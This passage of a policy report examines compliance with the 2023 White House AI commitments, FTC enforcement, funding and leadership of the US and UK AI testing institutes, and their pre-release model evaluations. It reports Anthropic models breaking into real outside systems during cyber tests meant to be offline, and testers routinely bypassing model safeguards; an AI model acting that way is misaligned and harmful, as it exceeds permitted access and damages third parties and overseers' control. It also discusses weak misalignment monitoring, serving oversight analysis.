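Companies' own progress reports did not establish whether they had kept the commitments. Eight signatories published accounts of how they were meeting them, and the researchers disagreed with parts of several. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, which the researchers thought should mean more than publication. Salesforce cited its bug-bounty scheme but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each commitment beside what the company had done about it, though this is still the company's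 own account.

### Whether the study was fair to late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged about 43%. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. It had announced a plan to label AI-generated images, but got no points for marking content because it had not shown that the labels were in use. Anthropic, which made no images, got full marks on that commitment. Apple would still be last without it, with four points out of 26.

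At least one of Apple's zeros is also puzzling. The longer version gives Apple no point for safety evaluations and does not explain why, even though it describes results Apple had published on harmful answers and hostile prompts.

The September group scored 27 percentage points lower than the July group. Its companies had more than 15 months, so lack of time is a poor excuse. A better one is that the commitments suited some of them badly, since companies such as Palantir and Salesforce are not mainly model developers. But leaving out weight security for both groups, on which all eight September companies scored zero, only narrows the gap to 25 points.

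Part of the gap comes from the scoring method. Companies could earn two information-sharing points largely by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. Its six members in the study averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 39%, but the two points account for at most 7 percentage points of that difference. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments, which seems the most likely explanation for most of the rest.

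### Whether weight security should be public

The 17% average for weight security is the study's most alarming figure and one of the hardest to interpret. A well-protected company might publish very little about its defences, because a detailed plan would help thieves. Meta's zero is harder still to interpret, because the company deliberately releases the weights of its Llama models and the commitment covers only unreleased weights.

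Some disclosure seems safe, however. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so rivals could probably have published as much without harm. A thief gains little from learning that a company has an insider-threat programme or that outside specialists tested its defences. Companies could give the more useful details, such as which staff have access and which attacks succeeded, to an inspector who publishes only a verdict. The White House text provided for no such inspector, so the public had to either trust the companies or assume the worst.

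### What reviewers learned from private evidence

In 2026 outsiders got a chance to compare a company's public and private evidence. Anthropic published a risk report in August in which it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims the company did not intend, as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for the non-profit evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report.

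Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

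Monitoring of this kind was not among the 2023 promises, but the finding is a reason for caution about any score based on public documents, because a company can describe a safeguard truthfully and leave out the cases in which it performed badly. One review can't show how common this is. The review was also fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not examine the monitoring system themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It did not veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a company that disliked a review could use such a right to keep it from the public.

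METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers Anthropic's February 2026 report. The reviewers had some non-public material and still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this kind of work to Google, Meta and OpenAI, and also covered Anthropic. All four companies had agreed to take part, and the exercise could not cover a developer that refused.

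Public evidence also may not show that a safeguard has stopped working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anyone who checked the company's published safeguards during those 11 months would have found the filters listed. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in the August risk report.

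Sometimes a company does not itself know whether it has kept its promises. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cyber tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff preparing material to share with METR then found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for outside review had thus uncovered an incident before the reviewers read anything.

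### The Federal Trade Commission

Four days after the commitments were announced, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat a broken commitment as a deceptive business practice. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that the FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

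Some of the White House promises fit that test much better than others. If a company told customers that its image generator marks every picture, and the marks were missing, the FTC could use the product, look for the marks and argue that customers had relied on them. A false claim about an insider-threat programme would be harder to pursue. The FTC would need internal records to prove that the programme did not exist, and would then have to argue that the false claim mattered to someone choosing a chatbot.

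The FTC can get such information without a company's consent. It can demand documents in an investigation, and Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file reports for a study even if it suspects no wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used that power to study AI investments and partnerships at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It could have used a similar order to ask about the commitments. Congress can also subpoena company records, and state attorneys general can demand documents under their own laws against deceptive practices. But companies write these reports themselves, and checking them against the companies' systems would require a right to inspect those systems.

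The FTC publicly took a broad view of which promises companies must keep. It warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. It also pointed to its cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp, two health companies it accused of sharing personal data for advertising after promising to keep it private. But those companies had made specific promises to their own customers, while a pledge to the White House about catastrophic risk is less directly connected to a sale.

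The FTC appears to have brought no public case enforcing the White House commitments. It may have made private inquiries, since it does not usually announce investigations. Its earlier AI work was largely about exaggerated claims for what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. In one typical case, covered in Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*, the FTC accused Cleo AI of misleading users about the size and timing of cash advances.

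A case over the commitments became less likely under President Trump. Andrew Ferguson argued that the FTC had no authority to regulate AI, and he repeated this to Congress after becoming the agency's chairman, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve*. But holding a company to its promises is not quite the same as regulating AI. In July 2026 the FTC proposed using its deception power against developers that secretly steer their models' answers, including towards an ideology, so it was willing to apply existing law to AI when the subject interested the administration.

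Relying on the FTC also gives developers a reason to avoid precise claims about their safety work, because the agency can disprove those more easily than vague ones. The law covers misleading omissions, which limits the advantage of being vague, but a company's lawyers would still have reason to prefer the vague wording that made the commitments hard to check.

### More evaluators or a right to inspect

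Some of the checking needed neither evaluators nor new powers. Four academics scored every signatory from public documents, and a small White House team could have done the same in 2024. It could also have asked each company for a progress report after six months, as Wang and colleagues recommend for future commitments. The companies could have refused, but a refusal would have been public and embarrassing. The administration did neither, and a lack of technical capacity does not explain why.

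More government evaluators would have helped check claims that anyone can test on a released model. They could have compared a company's published account of a model's abilities and limits with their own results, or tried to strip the watermark from its images. They could also have written the missing measures of success, such as which dangers a red-teaming programme had to cover. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published enough to show that they covered every danger on the White House list. Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming, but the researchers found no sign that it had tested for self-replication.

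Evaluators outside the company could not have found out who had access to its weights, whether its insider-threat programme existed, or what happened in tests it never published. They would also have struggled to tell whether a test took place before a release or was written up afterwards. A company can open these records voluntarily, as Anthropic did for METR, but it then chooses the reviewer and the terms. By November 2026 METR had much deeper access to Anthropic, but the company still removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A right to inspect would let a government choose which records to see and when, and would also cover companies that had never given outsiders access.

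A right to inspect would be of little use to an agency without skilled staff. Anthropic's wider search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and the company used its own model, Claude, to read them. An inspector with a legal order but no technical team would have had to accept the company's summary.

Even a well-staffed inspection would leave some disputes unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. Companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on a safety test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. METR faced a version of this problem in November 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's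 account of how far AI could automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report and extensive other internal data. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they could conclude only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

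## Money, staff and leadership at the US and UK institutes

The British and American governments both announced testing institutes in November 2023. Three years later the British institute had six to eight times as much money as the American one and more than three times the staff, although most leading developers are American. The US institute had lost three directors since February 2025.

The table covers both institutes before and after their name changes. The two countries' budget years differ, so the amounts are only roughly comparable. A dash marks a missing figure.

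| Year | Institute | Money | Staff | Head | Official purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK | £100 million to start | One frontier AI researcher at first | Ian Hogarth (chair) | Safety research and help for British AI, later evaluation |
| 2023 | US | — | — | None until February 2024 | Evaluations and standards |
| 2024 | UK | The same £100 million, to last until 2030 | More than 30 technical researchers in May | Hogarth (chair) | Evaluations, research and international coordination |
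| 2024 | US | $10 million for 2024/2025 | About a dozen | Elizabeth Kelly | Evaluations and standards |
| 2025 | UK | — | — | From September, an interim director from GCHQ | AI security, under a new name |
| 2025 | US | First part of a $10 million loan | — | Kelly until February | From June, industry's main contact in government for testing |
| 2026 | UK | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | More than three times the US figure | — | AI security |
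| 2026 | US | $10 million from Congress and about $5 million from the loan; $27 million requested for 2027 | Less than a third of the UK figure | Collin Burns for four days, then Chris Fall, then NIST's head as acting director | Adoption of American AI, competition with China, and security |

### How far apart the budgets are

The UK institute started with much more money than the US institute, but its early lead was smaller than it appears from the original sums. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed the UK institute's £100 million as funding until 2030. Spread evenly over seven years, that is about £14 million a year, less than twice the US institute's budget at the time.

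Published comparisons for 2026 disagree about the size of the gap. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the UK institute had almost six times as much. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, because the loan was spread over 2025 and 2026. The two ratios imply nearly the same British budget:

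$10 million × 8 = $80 million

$15 million × 6 = $90 million

At that rate the original £100 million would have lasted about a year and a half, so the British government must have added to it.

The Associated Press figure is the better guide to what the US institute can rely on, because the loan covers only two years. The loan also had a narrower purpose, mainly to help federal agencies adopt AI safely and to test models for abilities with both civilian and military uses. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records that the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, transferred $4.3 million for IT modernisation in 2025. This was probably the first part of the loan, and it would have left slightly more than half for 2026.

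Congress set a maximum of $10 million for the institute but no minimum. The explanatory text for the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the institute.

A third comparison, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, seems too high. IFP calculated in 2026 that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its institute if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does. That is about ten times the British budget implied by the other two comparisons, but the US federal government spends only about four times as much as the British government, so the equivalent would be nearer $350 million. IFP may have used a larger British figure. Its main point still holds, because $350 million is more than 20 times what the US institute had.

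### How many people the budget could pay for

IFP also estimated what the US institute would need to do its job. It started from the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the commerce secretary's announcement of the institute's new role. It then talked to leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with staffing at institutions such as the UK institute.

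A limited centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and do some research on foreign competition, but it would have little time to work with companies, other governments or the intelligence agencies. A centre that could do every task would cost up to $84 million. IFP assigned $24.6 million of this to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to running tests and tracking AI progress, $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million or so covered managers, support staff, contracts, computing and other overheads.

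IFP expected the tests to last many years before needing major updates, which would let staff move from building them to running them. This looks optimistic, because AI models have largely solved many tests that were hard for them in 2025. A full centre might need to keep spending heavily on new tests.

Computing is estimated at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year for the full centre. Testing needs far less computing power than training, so the US institute could do a lot without matching Britain's public computing resources.

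Staff cost far more. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 for benefits and NIST's internal costs. This gives about $350,000 per technical employee. If the institute spent its entire budget on such people, it could employ at most:

$10 million ÷ $350,000 = 28 people

$15 million ÷ $350,000 = 42 people

An institute also needs managers, contracts and computers. IFP added 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then 18% of the new total for contracts and computing, and assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. The last column of the table includes these allowances.

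| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Technical staff if they took all the money | Technical staff after other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's 2026 appropriation | 28 | 19–20 |
| $15 million | The appropriation and half the loan | 42 | 28–30 |
| $20 million | A House bill of June 2026 | 57 | 38–40 |
| $27 million | The administration's request for 2027 | 77 | 51–54 |
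| $84 million | IFP's full centre | 240 | 158–168 |
| $100 million | An amendment withdrawn in June 2026 | 285 | 189–200 |

NIST's plans for 2027 provide a check on this method. NIST requested an extra $16 million for the institute, which would pay for 30 to 32 technical staff on IFP's assumptions. It listed 34 new posts, 29 of them technical. It planned to pay less than IFP assumed, with specialist salaries of $143,913 or $169,279, but to spend more on non-staff costs. Pay and benefits made up only $5.1 million of the increase, partly because NIST expected posts to be empty for a quarter of the year.

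The posts include two specialists in offensive cyber operations and two physical scientists but no biologist, although the request mentions chemical and biological threats. The institute would therefore have to rely on other agencies for much of its knowledge of weapons. IFP expected this and suggested the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security as partners.

### Departures and changes of purpose

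Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, layoffs across NIST affected 73 staff before the institute changed its name that June. NIST says Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

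The US institute's new name omitted "Safety", and commercial aims became more prominent. SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported that the institute would be industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. By March 2026, its official focus areas were AI adoption at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026).

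The institute's work changed less than the way it was described. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. It had also kept Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. The 2027 budget request allocated $11 million of the proposed increase to rapid testing of American and foreign models, including for national security threats. A name change is therefore weak evidence that a government has stopped caring about dangerous AI abilities.

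Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name four months earlier. That September the government chose a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as interim director, which brought the institute closer to the security agencies. Transformer also reported that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, advised the prime minister on AI.

The US institute's leadership became much less stable in 2026. In April the Commerce Department's new choice as director, Collin Burns, lasted four days before the White House had him removed. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to that company was part of the reason for his removal. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then also became acting director, and the institute still had no permanent leader in November.

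Burns's removal affects the institute's recruitment, because it needs to hire from AI companies. If a candidate can lose a post because the White House is on bad terms with a former employer, researchers have less reason to apply from that company or from others that might fall out of favour later.

### The reporting line to the White House

In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and the US institute adopted it that autumn when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

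Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The evidence for the arrangement is therefore thin, and it does not show that anyone in the White House changed a test result.

Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings that displeased the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts served the public best. Others thought that a closer relationship with the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. This view has some merit, since Transformer described the institute as a marginal participant in that year's decisions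 about restricting particular models.

In Britain, Leung also advises the prime minister, which suggests that closeness to the head of government need not be harmful. But her position is public, whereas an informal reporting line leaves outsiders unsure who sees a result first and who can ask for changes. The US institute was also more exposed to pressure because it had no statute of its own, depended on companies' goodwill for access to closed models, and had an acting director who already had another job. The current and proposed organisation charts in NIST's 2027 budget submission showed six laboratories and a programme on management quality, but not the institute.

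### Money and legal status in Congress

The administration's 2027 budget request would have raised the institute's funding from a base of $11 million to $27 million, or to $28 million according to *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). This was the only programme increase the administration requested at NIST. The agency's total funding would have fallen from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although about two thirds of the cut came from not renewing one-off projects that Congress had added. Quantum science would have lost 32% of its funding and biotechnology 35%.

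The increase would also have raised the number of published evaluations planned for 2027 from four to eight, but the administration then halted publication in June. IFP pointed out that officials had prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two 2026 models with much stronger cyber abilities. The amount requested was close to IFP's figure for a limited centre and less than a third of its figure for a full one.

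Congress had not settled NIST's funding for fiscal year 2027 by mid-November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved the House's spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to Gates and Szakal, that bill would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration wanted. The Senate's version was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the budget year (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

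A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the institute a basis in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate. The bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation permits funding but doesn't provide it, so the institute would still depend on the yearly spending bills.

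Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called his own $20 million figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer attributed the $20 million to a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that the science committee was satisfied with a small institute.

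Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, had already written $100 million into a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would also move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It stalled mainly because most Democrats opposed overriding many state AI laws, as the draft would do. The narrower bill calls for a study of such a move instead. Some legislators have considered moving the institute to the Department of Energy, Defense or State, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote business and might find it awkward to deliver bad news about an American product.

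The EPIC Act, another bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work. IFP recommends using the foundation to fund fellowships and partnerships, while Congress continues to provide the core budget. The foundation could avoid some federal hiring limits, but it would also let AI developers help pay for the body that tests their models. The institute would need strict rules on donations to avoid the doubts that already exist about the independence of outside evaluators.

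### Money, pay rules and political protection

Federal pay is lower than what AI companies and even some non-profits offer. NIST's top salary for the new posts is $169,279, while METR's pay for technical roles starts at $200,000. But the UK institute's top salary is close to NIST's, at $175,000, and the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. Pay therefore makes hiring harder in both countries but doesn't explain the difference in staff numbers.

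The US institute also had ways round the ordinary pay scale. IFP noted that existing rules let NIST pay senior scientists above the usual maximum. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as well as federal jobs. These routes suit a few senior people or short projects better than a large permanent team. The proposed limit on technical experts could become an obstacle if Congress raised the budget to $100 million.

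Money limited the institute's size more directly. At IFP's rate, $15 million could have paid for at most 42 qualified researchers, however many applied. It is less clear that money was the problem at the start. The institute had about a dozen staff in October 2024. If its first $10 million was for one year, it could have afforded about 20 technical staff, so it hired more slowly than its budget allowed. If the money had to last two years, a dozen was close to the limit.

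The sums were small by federal standards. Raising the institute's budget from $15 million to IFP's full $84 million would have taken another $69 million, about 8% of what NIST's laboratory programmes received in 2026, excluding special projects. IFP estimated that NIST's managers could redirect roughly 70% of the laboratory account, but they would have had to reconcile any transfer with Congress's $10 million ceiling. IFP also suggested a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. Anthropic had lobbied in 2023 for an extra $15 million a year for NIST's AI work, equal to the institute's whole budget three years later, and by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

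The American institute's shortage of money was largely a political choice. Britain changed its governing party in July 2024, and its institute went on to receive far more than the original £100 million would have provided. After the US changed presidents, the American institute had roughly the same appropriation and a new purpose. In early 2023 a government could reasonably say that it had not had time to build a testing team. By 2026 the United States had a respected team, a published estimate of what a proper one would cost, and support from both parties on the House science committee, but the team was still small.

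By that year a lack of political protection limited the existing staff's work more than a lack of money did. A larger budget would not have kept Burns in his job, found a permanent successor to Fall or settled who could see the institute's findings before the public. Obernolte's bill would help with some of this, because legal status would make the institute harder to abolish and might make its jobs look safer to recruits. But giving the institute a name and tasks in law does not by itself stop a president from replacing its director. Congress would also have to add a protection such as a fixed term, or a rule that the director can be dismissed only for misconduct, and the courts might not uphold such a rule.

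## How government testers obtain models and what their tests change

The UK and US institutes have both needed a developer's consent to test a closed model before its release. They don't need consent to test a model with published weights, because anyone can download it. The table shows who can stop the process at each stage.

| Stage | Closed model before release | Model with published weights |
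|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The developer or the government, by declining | Nobody, since the test needs no agreement |
| Access | The developer, which chooses the version and the number of days | Nobody, though testers need machines that can run the model |
| Testing | The developer, by ending access, or the institute | The institute or its government |
| Feedback | The institute can withhold a finding, and the developer can ignore it | The same, but a fix does not reach copies that people have already downloaded |
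| Publication | The institute or its government | The institute or its government |
| Release | The developer, or a government with a separate legal power | Nobody, once the weights are out |

### British access after the promises of 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak said at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that nobody had explained what the companies would share. The word "or" also meant that a company could meet these terms by giving priority access to a product already on sale.

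The Bletchley summit that November produced a longer text, but its promises were no clearer, and it did not commit any company to hand over a model. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies, none of them Chinese. They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that tests should take place both before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations happened.

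A week later, British ministers described a firmer deal. According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), companies at the summit had committed to working with the new institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing". Perhaps the companies had promised more in conversation than in the statement, or ministers had interpreted the statement generously. No published text specified which models the promise covered, which version the testers would get or how long they would have.

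By April 2024 only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute a model before release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the Politico report behind the Seoul criticism. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model on sale to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

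Clark had a point about the difficulty. Charnock and colleagues explain that a developer has to assign staff to supervise outside testers and protect its secrets, and that a long test can disrupt the release schedule. But a company can choose to accept these burdens, and Google DeepMind had evidently found a way to do so.

Meanwhile, the UK institute (AISI) announced its first published results in its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024. They came from frontier models that were already public, which it could test without permission. The institute had built a large team of evaluators faster than it had obtained access to unreleased models. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models acting on their own.

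Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic let the UK institute test a near-final version of its next model, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argues that this access was probably as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The argument relies on Anthropic's silence, so it is not conclusive. Still, a tester with a few days and shallow access can easily miss an ability that users find after months of trying.

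### The American agreements

The US institute got its first formal access on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum of understanding with each of Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive major new models before and after release, work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the UK institute.

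NIST presented these agreements as building on the White House commitments of July 2023. Those commitments gave government testers no access to models, so the US government needed another 13 months and a new institute to obtain it from two of the seven original signatories. The agreements outlasted Biden's executive order, though the institute later renegotiated them.

On 5 May 2026 the institute added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. xAI had never signed the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta had signed them but were in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement. The new agreements allow tests in classified environments and let specialists from other agencies take part, which partly makes up for the institute's lack of its own weapons experts.

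NIST also gave two signs that access had deepened as well as widened. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and some of the more than 40 evaluations the institute had completed were of models that were still unreleased. The UK institute had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025. The two figures may count different things, since one model can need several evaluations, but the smaller American team had clearly been active.

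The agreements depended on goodwill from both sides. Later in 2026, Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a section of its website about the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft that May.

### What the testers found

The table gives the main cyber results from tests of three models. In the cyber challenges, the model has to find a hidden "flag". The simulated network attack has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely.

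| Model and date | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), autumn 2024 | 40 public challenges, US institute | 32.5% | 35% for the best comparison model |
| The same | Apprentice-level challenges, UK institute | 36% | 29% for the best comparison model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Expert-level challenges, UK institute | 73% | No model could complete one before April 2025 |
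| The same | Simulated network attack, UK institute | 3 of 10 attempts completed | No earlier model had finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version), May 2026 | The same attack | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 for the April version |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The same attack, both institutes | 1 of 10 | — |
| The same | Turning known flaws into working attacks, both institutes | 32.2% | 76.2% on average for leading US models |

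The 2024 test was the first that the two institutes ran jointly before a release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. On the 40 public challenges, the upgraded model solved 13 and the best of the others solved 14, a difference too small to show which was better. The UK institute had written 32 of its 47 challenges privately. Private challenges are more informative because a developer cannot have trained its model on them, even by accident.

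The biology results depended on how the testers set up the model. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, the model did about as well as the comparison models and mostly scored well below human experts. When the US institute gave it specialist biology software, it sometimes beat the experts. The UK institute also ran biology tests but chose not to publish the results.

Both institutes also tried to bypass the model's safeguards, and both usually succeeded. The US institute needed only methods that were already public. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published them four weeks later. Anthropic could therefore act on the findings before release, but customers and legislators learned of them only when the model was in use. NIST cautioned that a developer has other ways to prevent misuse and that these results were not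 enough to determine how risky the model was. It also called the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources.

The institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way soon afterwards, according to AISI. Testing time remained short. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, too little for its usual quality checks and report. The developer's schedule limited this test more than the testers' skill did.

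### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. A government's own measurements were especially useful in this dispute because a developer has commercial reasons to make its model sound powerful.

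AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack that the UK institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave the model a foothold in the network and up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who let it use more tokens could probably get better results.

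The test network was much easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had no defenders watching for intruders and little of the usual protective software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The UK institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. In a second simulation, of an industrial control system, the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure was weak evidence that it could not attack such equipment.

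A newer version of the model completed both simulations in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. It completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten, but these samples are small. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 37% of the time. Completing the industrial simulation is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

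After the May result, the best model could finish every cyber simulation the UK institute had. The institute had already announced plans for harder ones with active monitoring and real-time defence.

### Open-weight models and Kimi K3

Governments have never needed permission to test a model whose weights are public, and their testers get the white-box access that developers of closed models seldom allow. They can also test the same model again years later. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders need stable access to a model to repeat an earlier test, and the developer of a closed model can end that access by replacing the model.

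The two institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before its weights became public in July 2026. Moonshot made the model available to customers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes took a week to examine it and released their joint results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

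NIST reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best recent models in both cyber tests. The gap was clearest in the test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Leading American models gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome in that test, in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The institutes could measure Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without Moonshot's help, but their finding that it trailed the American models relied on the cooperation of American developers. The institutes tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

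TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence. The assessment gave defenders a few days' notice, but neither institute could have stopped the release. If later testers find a dangerous ability in Kimi K3, nobody can recall the copies.

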